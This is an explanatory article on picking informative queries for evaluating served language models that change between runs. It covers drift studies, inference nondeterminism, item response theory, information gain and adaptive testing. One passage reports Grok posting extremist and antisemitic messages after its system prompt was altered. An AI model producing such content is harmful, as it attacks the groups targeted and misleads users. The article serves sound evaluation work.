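# Choosing informative evaluation queries for AI models that change between runs

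## What an evaluator asks, and how a model changes between runs

Evaluating an AI model means sending it inputs, collecting the answers and inferring from them how the model will behave on other inputs. There are too many possible inputs to send them all, so the evaluator has to choose. Experimental design, educational testing and control engineering all have methods for choosing well, but most assume that the thing being tested stays the same between measurements. That assumption often fails for language models that companies serve over the internet.

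Suppose a team relies on such a model and can send it 200 evaluation queries a week. The provider may have updated the model since last week without announcing it. Which queries the team should send depends on what it wants to find out. It may want to know how good the model is now at the team's own kind of work, or only whether anything has changed. If something has changed, the team will eventually want to know what. If the provider offers two versions, the team will want to know which is better.

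A query is one input that an evaluator sends to a model. A query in a fixed, scored set is called an item or a question. A run is one round of evaluation, during which the evaluator treats the model as fixed; the team does one run a week. An endpoint is the address through which a provider serves a model, and the provider can change what is behind that address without notice. A model can give different answers to the same query, and the probabilities of those answers make up the query's response distribution. Drift is any change in that distribution over time, gradual or abrupt, whatever the cause.

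### A query can answer one question and be useless for another

The standard historical example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. In the first version of the study, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 got 97.6% right in March and 2.4% in June. Scientific American reported these figures to a wide audience in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

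All 500 numbers in the original set were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers instead and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The original set was therefore very good at detecting the change, and ten of its queries would have been enough. But it could not measure mathematical skill, because a model that always answers "prime" scores 100%.

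Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 composites. On this set, GPT-4 fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 labeled nearly every number composite, so its 51.1% is about what a constant guess would score. The two groups still disagree about whether the March version could really test for primes, and this seems to be because they used different queries. Chen and colleagues drew their composites uniformly from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where more than half of all composites are even and can be recognized by their last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30 and judged all four versions "equally awful" on the rest.

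Accuracy can also understate how much a model has changed. On a second task, counting the happy numbers in an interval, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by 17.6 points between March and June, but 77.2% of its final answers were different. Accuracy doesn't change when one wrong count replaces another. Part of any such mismatch is noise, since two runs of an unchanged version would also disagree on some answers. A team that wants to know whether anything has changed should therefore compare the answers themselves, though the mismatch matters little if the team only wants to know how good the model is.

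The queries in the study that best showed what had changed came in pairs. Chen and colleagues asked the prime-number questions with and without an instruction to reason step by step. In March, the instruction raised GPT-4's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, it changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, and the average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to about four. The new version was ignoring the instruction, which could not be seen from either prompt alone.

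Whether a new version is better can also depend on how its output is used. On the coding task, the June GPT-4 scored lower because it added text around its code, and the test counted only output that ran exactly as delivered. This is a regression for a team that feeds the output straight into another program, but someone reading the answer on a screen might well prefer the added text.

### Why the same query can bring back two answers

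Before the team can attribute a change in its results to an update, it has to know how much the results vary without one. Some of that variation is sampling noise. If the model answers 80% of the team's kind of question correctly, its score on a run of 200 questions has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points and will usually fall between 74% and 86%. If each week's run draws new questions, two weekly scores have to differ by about eight points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. To detect a fall from 80% to 77% four times out of five, the team would need roughly 2,900 questions in each run, which is more than fourteen weeks of budget.

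Random sampling also makes a model's output vary between runs. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If there are two candidates whose scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is drawn 73% of the time at T = 1 and 99.995% of the time at T = 0.1. At T = 0, the software picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing at random.

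Most commercial endpoints don't always give the same answer to the same query, even at temperature zero, and rounding is part of the reason. Computers hold these scores to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A model's forward pass (the computation that produces the scores) contains many such sums.

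The order can differ between two identical requests because a server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' traffic slightly affects the rounding in the team's query. A common explanation is instead that the parallel cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order. Horace He argues in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that this is mostly wrong, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one processor, gives results identical to the last bit.

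These differences are tiny and change the output only when two tokens are almost tied for most likely. He asked the large open model Qwen3-235B to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that fixes the order of the sums whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. That software was slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 55 in the first deterministic version and 42 in an improved one.

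A different phrase for a birthplace is harmless, but when a model reasons at length before answering, an early difference in wording can change the rest of its reasoning. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of thirty competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the twelve set-ups. In 32-bit arithmetic, its accuracy did not vary. The two models without long reasoning varied by less than two points in BF16, and on MATH500, a much larger set, no model varied by more than 1.6. The largest variation therefore occurred with a long-reasoning model on a very small test, which is a common combination.

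A changed answer at temperature zero is therefore not, by itself, evidence of an update. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites OpenAI's warning that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and the "system_fingerprint" field that OpenAI supplies to help users track such changes. The team also has to judge whether a model is the same by its response distributions. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) define two endpoints as equivalent only if their response distributions agree for every prompt. When they sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the tokens' log probabilities were never quite constant but fluctuated around a steady average. Drift would be a change in that average or in the fluctuations.

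### What can change, and how fast

Much of what changes behind an endpoint between an evaluator's runs is something other than the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), though people tend to think of an update as a new set of weights.

| What changes | The weights | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| A newly trained version (fine-tuning, further reinforcement learning, a smaller model trained to copy a larger one) | Replaced | Long preparation, then a switch in one step |
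| Quantization: the same weights stored with fewer bits each | Rounded | One step, at any time |
| The system prompt: standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text | Untouched | Minutes |
| Routing, hardware, compilers | Untouched | Hour by hour, often for only a share of requests |
| Tools and default settings around an agent | Untouched | With each software release |
| Stored memory and retrieved documents | Untouched | From one conversation to the next |
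| Learning from use | Rewritten as the model works | Continuous |

Learning from use is the only row in which the weights would change during a run. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), it had not arrived at scale in frontier models as of January 2026. It is easy to confuse with memory, which leaves the weights unchanged. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, the name has been retrieved from a stored record and added to the text the model reads, so deleting the record removes the effect.

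Users suspect quantization more than any other change, but it is also the hardest for them to document. Chauvin and colleagues raise the possibility that some providers quietly serve quantized copies to save money, or lighter models at busy hours. Their hourly tracking of 189 endpoints found likely changes at several providers, but detecting a change does not reveal its cause. Anthropic denies ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

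If the weights stay the same, a provider can truthfully say that it has not changed the model even though its customers get different answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, therefore counts a faulty router or a new compiler setting as a change, just as it does fine-tuning. This definition is sensible for anyone who depends on the output, but a positive result then shows only that something has changed, and the team needs further queries to find the cause.

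### Changes that nobody announced

The fastest documented changes came through system prompts. On 14 May 2025, someone at xAI altered the prompt of Grok, its chatbot on X, and Grok began to bring up alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI called the edit "unauthorized", as it had called one in February, and then published the prompts on GitHub, The Decoder (2025) reported. On 7 July, a code update upstream of the chatbot restored outdated instructions, and Grok posted extremist and antisemitic messages. xAI blamed the prompt and not the language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. xAI said the update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). A short weekly run, at an hour unrelated to the fault, has about one chance in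 ten of falling inside such a window.

Infrastructure faults can last much longer and still go unnoticed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and September of that year. The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 were sent to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The peak was 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and below 0.0004% on Google's, so two teams testing Sonnet 4 through different endpoints in the same week were not testing quite the same system.

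At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, the team with 200 queries had a one in five chance of missing the fault entirely. At 16%, about 32 of its queries would have hit the fault. If, pessimistically, the wrong server halved the model's accuracy, a score of 80% would then have dropped by 6.4 points, still within the eight or so that separate two unchanged runs. These figures assume that each request was routed independently. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-ups to a misrouted request tended to go to the same wrong server, so a team that sent everything in one long session might have hit the fault in nearly every query or in none.

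The second fault, a misconfiguration on 25 August, occasionally gave high probability to tokens that did not belong in the text, such as Thai characters in an English answer. Benchmarks detect this poorly because the model often recovers from an isolated error and still reaches the right result. A script that looks for stray characters works well, and Anthropic has since added such tests. The third fault, in a compiler, sometimes dropped the most probable token, but only at certain batch sizes and in certain configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic concedes that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which did not detect the problems users were reporting.

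A similar problem arose in the spring of 2026 in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes to its programming agent, Claude Code, and to two related products. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, which it reversed on 7 April. On 16 April it added a system-prompt line that capped the length of the model's messages. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that line. The harm appeared only when staff removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company removed the line on 20 April.

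The remaining change, made on 26 March, was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the reasoning was cleared again at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive until the bug was fixed on 10 April. The programming interface that outside evaluators usually query was unaffected throughout. Even inside Claude Code, no single query could have exposed the bug, because an evaluator would have had to start a session, leave it idle for more than an hour, and then return to it.

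## How much information a query gives

To use its 200 queries well, the team has to score candidate queries before sending them. Statisticians have two main scores for this. Fisher information suits estimating a number, such as how able the model is. Expected information gain also works for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has changed the model. Both scores need a response model, a formula for how the answers depend on what the team wants to learn.

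### Fisher information

The usual response model comes from item response theory (IRT), which psychometricians developed for educational tests. It puts the test-taker's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, b, on the same scale. In the one-parameter version, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the test-taker passes half the time. With ability one unit above the difficulty the pass rate is 73%, and with two units it is 88%. The two-parameter version adds a discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the pass rate climbs with ability:

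P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose the model's ability rises slightly. An item is good at showing the rise if its pass rate moves a lot and a single answer carries little noise. The slope of P is aP(1 − P), and the variance of a pass-or-fail answer is P(1 − P). Fisher information is the squared slope divided by the variance:

I = a²P(1 − P)

With a = 1, an item the model passes half the time has an information of 0.25. At a pass rate of 0.9 this falls to 0.09, and at 0.99 to 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of the maximum. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) gives the example of asking a frontier model for 1 + 1, where everyone knows the answer in advance.

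If the answers are independent once the ability is fixed, the total information is the sum of the information from each item. The standard error of the ability estimate is then roughly one divided by the square root of that total. The team's 200 queries give a standard error of 0.14 if the model passes each half the time, 0.24 at a pass rate of 0.9 and 0.71 at 0.99. In the last case the 95% interval is almost three units wide, about the distance between an item the model passes half the time and one it passes 95% of the time.

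High discrimination (a) helps only when an item's difficulty is close to the model's ability. When the two match, an item with a = 2 has an information of 1.0, four times the maximum for an item with a = 1. If the model's ability is two units above the item's difficulty, the information falls to 0.07 for a = 2 and 0.10 for a = 1. A set of high-discrimination items that closely matches this month's version can therefore become nearly useless after a large update.

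Lucky guesses also reduce the information a query gives. *Multidimensional Adaptive Testing with Optimal Design Criteria for Item Selection* (Mulder and van der Linden, 2009) uses a response model with a third parameter for the chance of guessing right. For a four-option question with a 25% chance of a lucky guess and a = 1, the paper's formula gives a maximum information of 0.155, compared with 0.25 without guessing. The question is then most informative at a pass rate of 68% rather than 50%.

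### Expected information gain

Dennis Lindley proposed a more general measure in 1956. The evaluator starts with a belief, a probability for each possible value of the unknown, and measures its uncertainty by its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain (EIG) of a query x is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after the answer y:

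EIG(x) = H[p(θ)] − E[H[p(θ | y, x)]]

Here θ can be anything the evaluator doesn't know. For example, it could be whether the model is "unchanged" or "regressed", with both equally likely. If the model passes a query half the time in either case, the result is as uncertain as a coin toss, but seeing it doesn't change the evaluator's belief about θ, so the information gain is 0 bits.

The model might pass another query 95% of the time if it is unchanged and 60% of the time if it has regressed. A pass has probability 0.775, raises the probability of "unchanged" only from 50% to 61%, and leaves 0.963 bits of uncertainty. A fail lowers the probability of "unchanged" to 11% and leaves 0.503 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.859 bits, so the gain is about 0.14 bits, most of it from the less likely answer, a fail. Ten such queries give quite strong evidence if the answers are independent.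 Ten passes put the odds at about 99 to 1 for "unchanged", while six passes and four fails, which is typical of a regressed model, put them at about 260 to 1 for "regressed".

The same quantity also equals the entropy of the answer minus the entropy that would remain if the evaluator already knew θ. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with made-up numbers for a game of 20 Questions about a hidden person. "Is this person European?" has an answer entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the player knew who the person was, so the gain is 0.80 bits. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has an answer entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain, so the gain is 0.01 bits. Evaluators of language models will often meet the same problem. A query whose answer varies from one request to the next looks informative, but much of that variation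 may be sampling noise.

This is consistent with the IRT result that a pass rate of 50% is best, because in the IRT formula the pass rate also climbs fastest there. The coin-toss query's pass rate doesn't depend on the unknown, so its discrimination and Fisher information are both zero. A team that picks queries only by whether their pass rates are near 50% will collect both informative queries and coin tosses.

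The information gain also depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. If the two hypotheses were GPT-4's original March and June pass rates on prime numbers, asking about a single prime would have given 0.84 bits about which version was answering, but almost none about mathematical skill.

### Several unknowns, and why good queries can be redundant

A model has more than one ability, and many tasks draw on two or more. Fisher information is then a matrix whose diagonal entries give the information about each ability and whose off-diagonal entries give the overlap between abilities. Mulder and van der Linden point out that the matrix of a single item always has rank one. A single item therefore measures only one weighted mixture of the abilities, however good it is.

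Suppose the team wants to measure reasoning and instruction-following separately, and the model passes every candidate query half the time. Queries that need both abilities equally (discrimination 1 on each) carry more total information than queries that need just one, so a team that ranks queries one by one would fill all 200 places with them. It could then estimate the sum of the two abilities precisely but could not estimate either one alone, because a gain in one could offset a loss in the other.

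| The 200 queries | Determinant of the information matrix | Variance of the two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All need both abilities | 0 | Unlimited |
| 100 need both, 100 need only reasoning | 625 | 0.04 and 0.08 |
| 100 need only reasoning, 100 only instruction-following | 625 | 0.04 and 0.04 |

To choose a set, the evaluator has to reduce the matrix to one number. D-optimal design maximizes the determinant, which makes the joint confidence region for all the abilities as small as possible. A-optimal design minimizes the sum of the variances. The first set is ruled out under either criterion. The other two are equal under D-optimality, but the set of single-ability queries is better under A-optimality. *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (2019) notes that D-optimality and its generalization, expected information gain, give the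 same choice however one parameterizes the unknowns, while A-optimality doesn't. For example, if the team reported reasoning in units ten times smaller, its variance would be a hundred times larger, and under A-optimality most of the budget would go to measuring reasoning.

Mulder and van der Linden tested these criteria in a simulation with two abilities and a pool of 200 items. Each test had five fixed items and 30 that a selection rule picked based on earlier answers, and they ran 900 tests for each rule. With random picks, the mean squared errors for the two abilities were 0.91 and 0.87. D-optimal picks reduced them to 0.43 and 0.45, and A-optimal picks to 0.44 and 0.43. A third criterion, E-optimality, is based only on the worst-measured combination of abilities, and it did worse than random selection, at 1.27 and 0.89. The simulated answers exactly followed the response model that the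 rules assumed, and the item parameters were known, so the gains with real test-takers are probably smaller.

Often only one of the abilities matters and the other is a nuisance, as when a coding test also depends on whether the model returns bare code without added text. In the same simulation, a variant of D-optimality that counts only the wanted ability reduced the error for that ability to 0.38, while the error for the other rose to 0.53. This rule sometimes picks an item that mainly measures the nuisance ability. When the team can't tell whether failures come from bad code or bad formatting, a few queries about formatting may be the quickest way to learn about the model's coding ability.

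Redundancy between queries also limits information gain. Suppose a fault has four equally likely causes, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. A query that separates causes 1 and 2 from causes 3 and 4 gains 1 bit. A paraphrase of that query would also gain 1 bit on its own, but the two together still gain only 1 bit. A query that separates causes 1 and 3 from causes 2 and 4 would provide the remaining bit. The evaluator therefore has to recompute the gain after each answer or compute it for the whole set of queries.

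### Choosing one step at a time, or planning

Most methods recompute the gain after every answer and then send the query with the highest gain. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, point out that this can fail when a step that gives little information has to come before one that gives a lot. The Claude Code bug that showed only in idle sessions is an example, because leaving a session alone gives the evaluator no information, so a rule that looks only one step ahead would never choose it.

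Planning several queries ahead takes much more computation than choosing one at a time. With 1,000 candidates and pass-or-fail answers, a one-step rule compares 1,000 values. A full three-step plan requires evaluating every sequence of three queries with every possible answer to the first two, which makes about four billion combinations.

A single step takes little compute in the simplest setting, which has one ability and pass-or-fail items. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.cat.fisher* (2026) computes Fisher information from an ability, a difficulty and a discrimination. Computing information gain takes a sum over perhaps a hundred possible ability values for each item, and a laptop can do this for a thousand items in under a second.

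The information a query gives is much harder to calculate when answers are free text. For each possible answer, the formula averages the answer's probability over every value of the unknown, then takes the logarithm. The standard method therefore runs one simulation inside another, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes the resulting estimates as biased and noisy. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (2018) proves that, under a condition on the response model, better algorithms can reduce the growth in computation to the inverse square of the error, so that halving the error takes four times the computation.

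The nesting disappears when there are only a few possible answers, because the program can sum over them directly. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for yes-or-no questions. An evaluator can get the same effect by grading every answer as pass or fail, but this discards the other information in the text.

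Hartmann and colleagues also moved most of the computation into training, by teaching a language model to ask informative questions with information gain as part of the reward. They compared their models on 20 Questions with BED-LLM, a method by Choudhury and colleagues that estimates the gain of each candidate question during the game. The trained models beat BED-LLM in two of four settings and used less than a twenty-fifth of the computation per game. Kriz and colleagues used a similar approach and found that rewarding information over several future questions can help in settings that need planning. These experiments were on guessing games and medical dialogues, so it is still unclear whether such a model would choose good evaluation queries.

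### Queries with different prices

So far we have assumed that every query costs the same. If the team paid by the token, a coding task with an information of 0.25 that uses 5,000 tokens would be worse value than a four-option question with an information of 0.155 that uses 200, because the short question gives about fifteen times as much information per token. However, cheaper questions may measure a different ability from the one the team cares about, and comparing information per token will not show whether they do.

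Robotics has a more awkward kind of cost, because a person has to rearrange the scene whenever the task changes. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, therefore score each possible trial as

information gain / (λ × switching cost + 1)

where λ sets how much the experimenter minds the cost. Staying with the current task costs nothing extra, so its score is just the information gain. If λ is 1 and a switch costs 3, a new task has to promise more than four times as much information to be worth the move.

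Tests of this approach used existing records from real and simulated robots, with between 4 and 11 policies (the programs that control the robot) and between 29 and 81 tasks. A small neural network predicted the results of every policy on every task, partly from the wording of the tasks, and the spread among ten of its predictions measured uncertainty. Each selection method ran for 1,500 trials, with three random seeds. Methods based on information gain clearly beat random selection at estimating average performance, often with less effort. They were only slightly better at predicting the full distribution of results, and not consistently across datasets.

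Part of the saving came simply from testing every policy on one task before moving to the next. On the two sets of real-robot records, this was generally better whether the task was chosen cleverly or at random. Anwar and colleagues also say that looking one step ahead is often not enough when switching tasks takes a lot of effort. Switching can take extra effort in language model evaluation too, for instance when each new task needs its own software environment or a different expert to grade the answers.

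### When the response model is wrong

The formulas above assume that the response model is already known. Truong and Koyejo stress that evaluators must first calibrate the items on a pilot sample of models. *Learning*, a chapter of the book's online edition, includes a discussion question on whether difficulties estimated from 2023 models still hold for 2024 models. The prime-number results give reason to doubt that they do, because primes were the easier items for one version of GPT-4 and composites were easier for the other. In the Rasch model, a change in ability θ moves the pass rates of all items in the same direction, so it cannot explain this reversal.

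If the response model is wrong, an ability estimate can be far from the truth and still have a small standard error. Suppose 100 of the team's 200 items have leaked into the AI model's training data. The AI model passes all of these and half of the other 100, whose difficulty matches its true ability of 0. The Rasch model treats all 150 passes as evidence of ability, so the estimate is 1.10 with a standard error of 0.16, almost seven standard errors too high. More leaked items would push the estimate further from the truth without giving the evaluator any more information about the AI model's ability.

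Choosing the most informative items can further inflate the estimated precision, because items whose discrimination was overestimated by chance during calibration are more likely to be selected. Items that share a template can have the same effect. If a model passes or fails ten variants of one puzzle together, they provide only as much information as one item, but the information sum counts them as ten.

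Another weakness of information gain is that it covers only the hypotheses on the evaluator's list. Suppose the update left the model's coding ability unchanged but made it wrap its code in extra text, so the team's script rejects every answer. If the only hypotheses are "unchanged" and "regressed", with pass rates of 95% and 60%, ten failures give odds of about a billion to one for "regressed". Although the arithmetic is correct, the team would look for a loss of skill that never happened.

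Choudhury and colleagues had a related problem when they used language models to generate hypotheses. The models were overconfident in a few possibilities, and even GPT-4o often proposed candidates that contradicted earlier answers. They therefore discarded inconsistent candidates, asked for more variety and weighted the remaining candidates equally. An evaluator can take similar precautions by adding an "other" hypothesis and choosing some queries at random, as Anwar and colleagues did for one choice in ten.

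### When the unknown moves

Adding up information across answers also assumes that the model's ability stays the same. Over four weeks the team collects 800 answers. If the model passes about half of them, the formula gives a standard error of 0.07. But suppose the provider updated the model after two weeks and its ability fell from 0 to −0.5. The pooled estimate would be about −0.25, which matches neither version's ability and is more than three of those standard errors from the current one's.

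Drift also distorts the choice of the next query. After the ten passes in the earlier example, the team is 99% sure that the model is unchanged. The query that gave 0.14 bits at the start now gives 0.008, so a rule that maximizes information gain will drop it. That is reasonable if the model can no longer change, but otherwise the team has stopped running the query that would catch a regression next week. To prevent this, the team has to lower its confidence between runs, by an amount that depends on how often it expects the provider to break something. If it expects a regression in one week out of ten, its confidence falls from 99% to 89% by the next run, and the query's information gain rises to 0.07 bits.

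## Adaptive tests that pick each question from the answers so far

Computerized adaptive testing applies the one-step rule to whole exams, including licensing exams for nurses and doctors. After each answer, a program re-estimates the candidate's ability and picks the unused item with the most Fisher information at that estimate. This suits a model that changes between runs, because each run estimates the model's ability afresh and picks items to match. However, the item difficulties come from models tested earlier, and different items may be hard for a new version.

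### The loop with numbers

The evaluator first calibrates the items by having many models answer all of them and fitting a difficulty and a discrimination to each item. These values then stay fixed. For a new model, the evaluator starts from a prior belief about its ability, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A program sends an item, records a pass or a fail, updates the ability estimate and repeats until the estimate's standard error falls below a chosen limit or the budget runs out.

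Suppose the team has a bank with items of every difficulty, all with a discrimination of 2. A common choice of estimate is the most probable ability given the prior and the answers. With this prior, it is the θ that satisfies

θ = Σ a(u − P)

where u is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and P is the probability of a pass at ability θ. The estimate starts at 0, so the program sends an item with difficulty 0, and the model passes. The new estimate is 0.52, because at that ability P is 0.74 and 2 × (1 − 0.74) = 0.52. The next item therefore has a difficulty of about 0.5.

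| Difficulty of the item | Answer | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pass | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | Pass | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | Fail | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | Pass | 0.83 | 0.48 |

These standard errors include the prior, which adds 1 to the total information. Each item adds at most 1, when it is perfectly matched, so reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes at least 11 items, and reaching 0.1 takes at least 99.

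### Testing a model while it trains

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used this loop in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* to test successive checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training. An early checkpoint guesses almost at random and a late one may answer most of a benchmark correctly, so no small fixed set of items suits both.

They used six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking: ARC Challenge (science), GSM8K (school mathematics), HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) and TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions). For each benchmark, they fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 pretrained models. They then tested six other models with public checkpoints, from Pythia-2.8B to K2-65B, whose relatives they had kept out of the fitting data. Each model had 61 to 94 checkpoints, which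 gave 2,802 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark.

In a simulation with HellaSwag, the most informative items went from very easy to very hard as ability rose steadily from −7 to +7 over 50 training checkpoints. The real checkpoints of OLMo1-7B showed a similar shift when each received 50 adaptively chosen HellaSwag items. Every checkpoint started with the same item. The first few answered it incorrectly and got easier items next, while later ones answered it correctly and got harder items.

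An adaptive test differs from ordinary benchmarking both in how it picks items and in how it scores them. To separate the two effects, Hofmann and colleagues also tried random items scored by plain accuracy and random items scored by estimated ability. They compared the methods on three measures:

- Ranking error is the number of places by which a checkpoint's rank on one benchmark misses its rank on another that targets the same skill. They paired ARC Challenge with MMLU and HellaSwag with WinoGrande. This is their test of validity.
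- Total variation adds up all the movements between neighboring checkpoints and divides by the net change over training. A curve that only rises has a value of about 1.
- Monotonicity is the rank correlation between the score and the order of the checkpoints. It falls when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that models have stopped improving on it.

| Items | Method | Ranking error | Total variation | Monotonicity |
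|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Random, accuracy | 20.0 | 29.0 | 0.47 |
| 10 | Random, ability | 14.1 | 18.2 | 0.48 |
| 10 | Adaptive, ability | 10.1 | 10.7 | 0.76 |
| 100 | Random, accuracy | 16.9 | 19.8 | 0.64 |
| 100 | Random, ability | 10.6 | 17.8 | 0.71 |
| 100 | Adaptive, ability | 8.7 | 6.1 | 0.85 |
| 500 | Random, accuracy | 9.1 | 10.2 | 0.79 |
| 500 | Random, ability | 8.4 | 10.9 | 0.85 |
| 500 | Adaptive, ability | 8.3 | 4.9 | 0.88 |

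Most of the improvement in ranking comes from the scoring. With 500 items, choosing them adaptively reduces the ranking error only from 8.4 to 8.3. Adaptive selection helps much more with steadiness, cutting total variation by more than half. On MMLU, the adaptive test had a lower ranking error and less variation than random sampling with fifty times as many items.

Hofmann and colleagues also compared their adaptive tests with five published methods for shrinking a benchmark to a fixed subset. The adaptive tests did better in every comparison at equal size, though their ranking error was only slightly lower than that of metabench, a subset built with IRT (8.6 versus 8.7). Another IRT-based subset, tinyBenchmarks, had a total variation of 30.5, worse than 100 random items. Lovish Madaan and colleagues had already criticized IRT methods for adding this kind of noise. Hofmann and colleagues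 confirm the problem but attribute it to fixed subsets rather than to IRT.

Fifty adaptive items even beat full benchmarks scored by accuracy, with a ranking error of 8.8 against 9.1 and a total variation of 6.5 against 23.8. The gap in total variation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the metric divides by the net change and so becomes huge when accuracy hardly rises over training, regardless of noise. Sampling noise alone cannot explain why the full benchmarks' 23.8 is more than twice the figure for 500 random items.

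Adaptive selection also avoided mislabeled questions. On MMLU, a random test of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabeled items on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive test of the same length. Strong and weak models do about equally well on a mislabeled item, so it has low discrimination and adaptive selection rarely picks it. In another trial, the program stopped once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighboring models on the leaderboard. OLMo1-7B then needed about 20 HellaSwag items early in training and more than 80 midway, so a fixed-length test would have been longer than necessary early on or too short midway.

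The method cannot tell how hard an item is if all 102 calibration models failed it, so it gives all such items the same difficulty value. A much better model soon reaches these items, and the test then cannot measure how much better it is. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the calibration regularly.

They also found that a single ability scale can hide a decline. Amber-6.7B's TruthfulQA score fell during training as the model became less truthful. But when they fitted one scale to all six benchmarks, its estimated ability rose, because the fit gave more weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. A team whose provider may trade one skill for another should therefore keep a separate scale for each skill.

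### Comparing versions that answered different questions

In a well-matched adaptive test, almost every model passes about half its items, so the pass rate is a poor measure of ability. Suppose an early checkpoint passes 20 of 40 items with difficulties near −1, and a later one passes 20 of 40 with difficulties near 1. Both score 50%, but their abilities are about two units apart. The evaluator can compare them because the calibration put all the items on one scale.

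Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, give the probability that one model is better than another after separate adaptive tests:

P(θ₁ > θ₂) = Φ((θ̂₁ − θ̂₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²))

Here θ̂ is an ability estimate, SE is its standard error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If last month's version has an estimated ability of 0.6 and this month's has 1.0, each with a standard error of 0.3, the probability that the new version is better is 83%. Halving both standard errors would raise this to 97% but take about four times as many items.

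The formula treats the item difficulties as exact, although they are estimates too. Errors in the difficulties largely cancel out of the comparison if both versions answer the same items, but not if they answer different ones. If each of 40 difficulties is off by about 1 in a random direction, the average difficulty is off by about 0.16, which raises a standard error from 0.3 to 0.34. That is tolerable, but if the errors were all in the same direction, adding more items would not reduce their effect.

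### How much of the saving comes from choosing well

Papers on adaptive testing often report that it cuts the number of test items by more than 90%. Much of that reduction comes from stopping the test early, which an evaluator can also do with items chosen at random.

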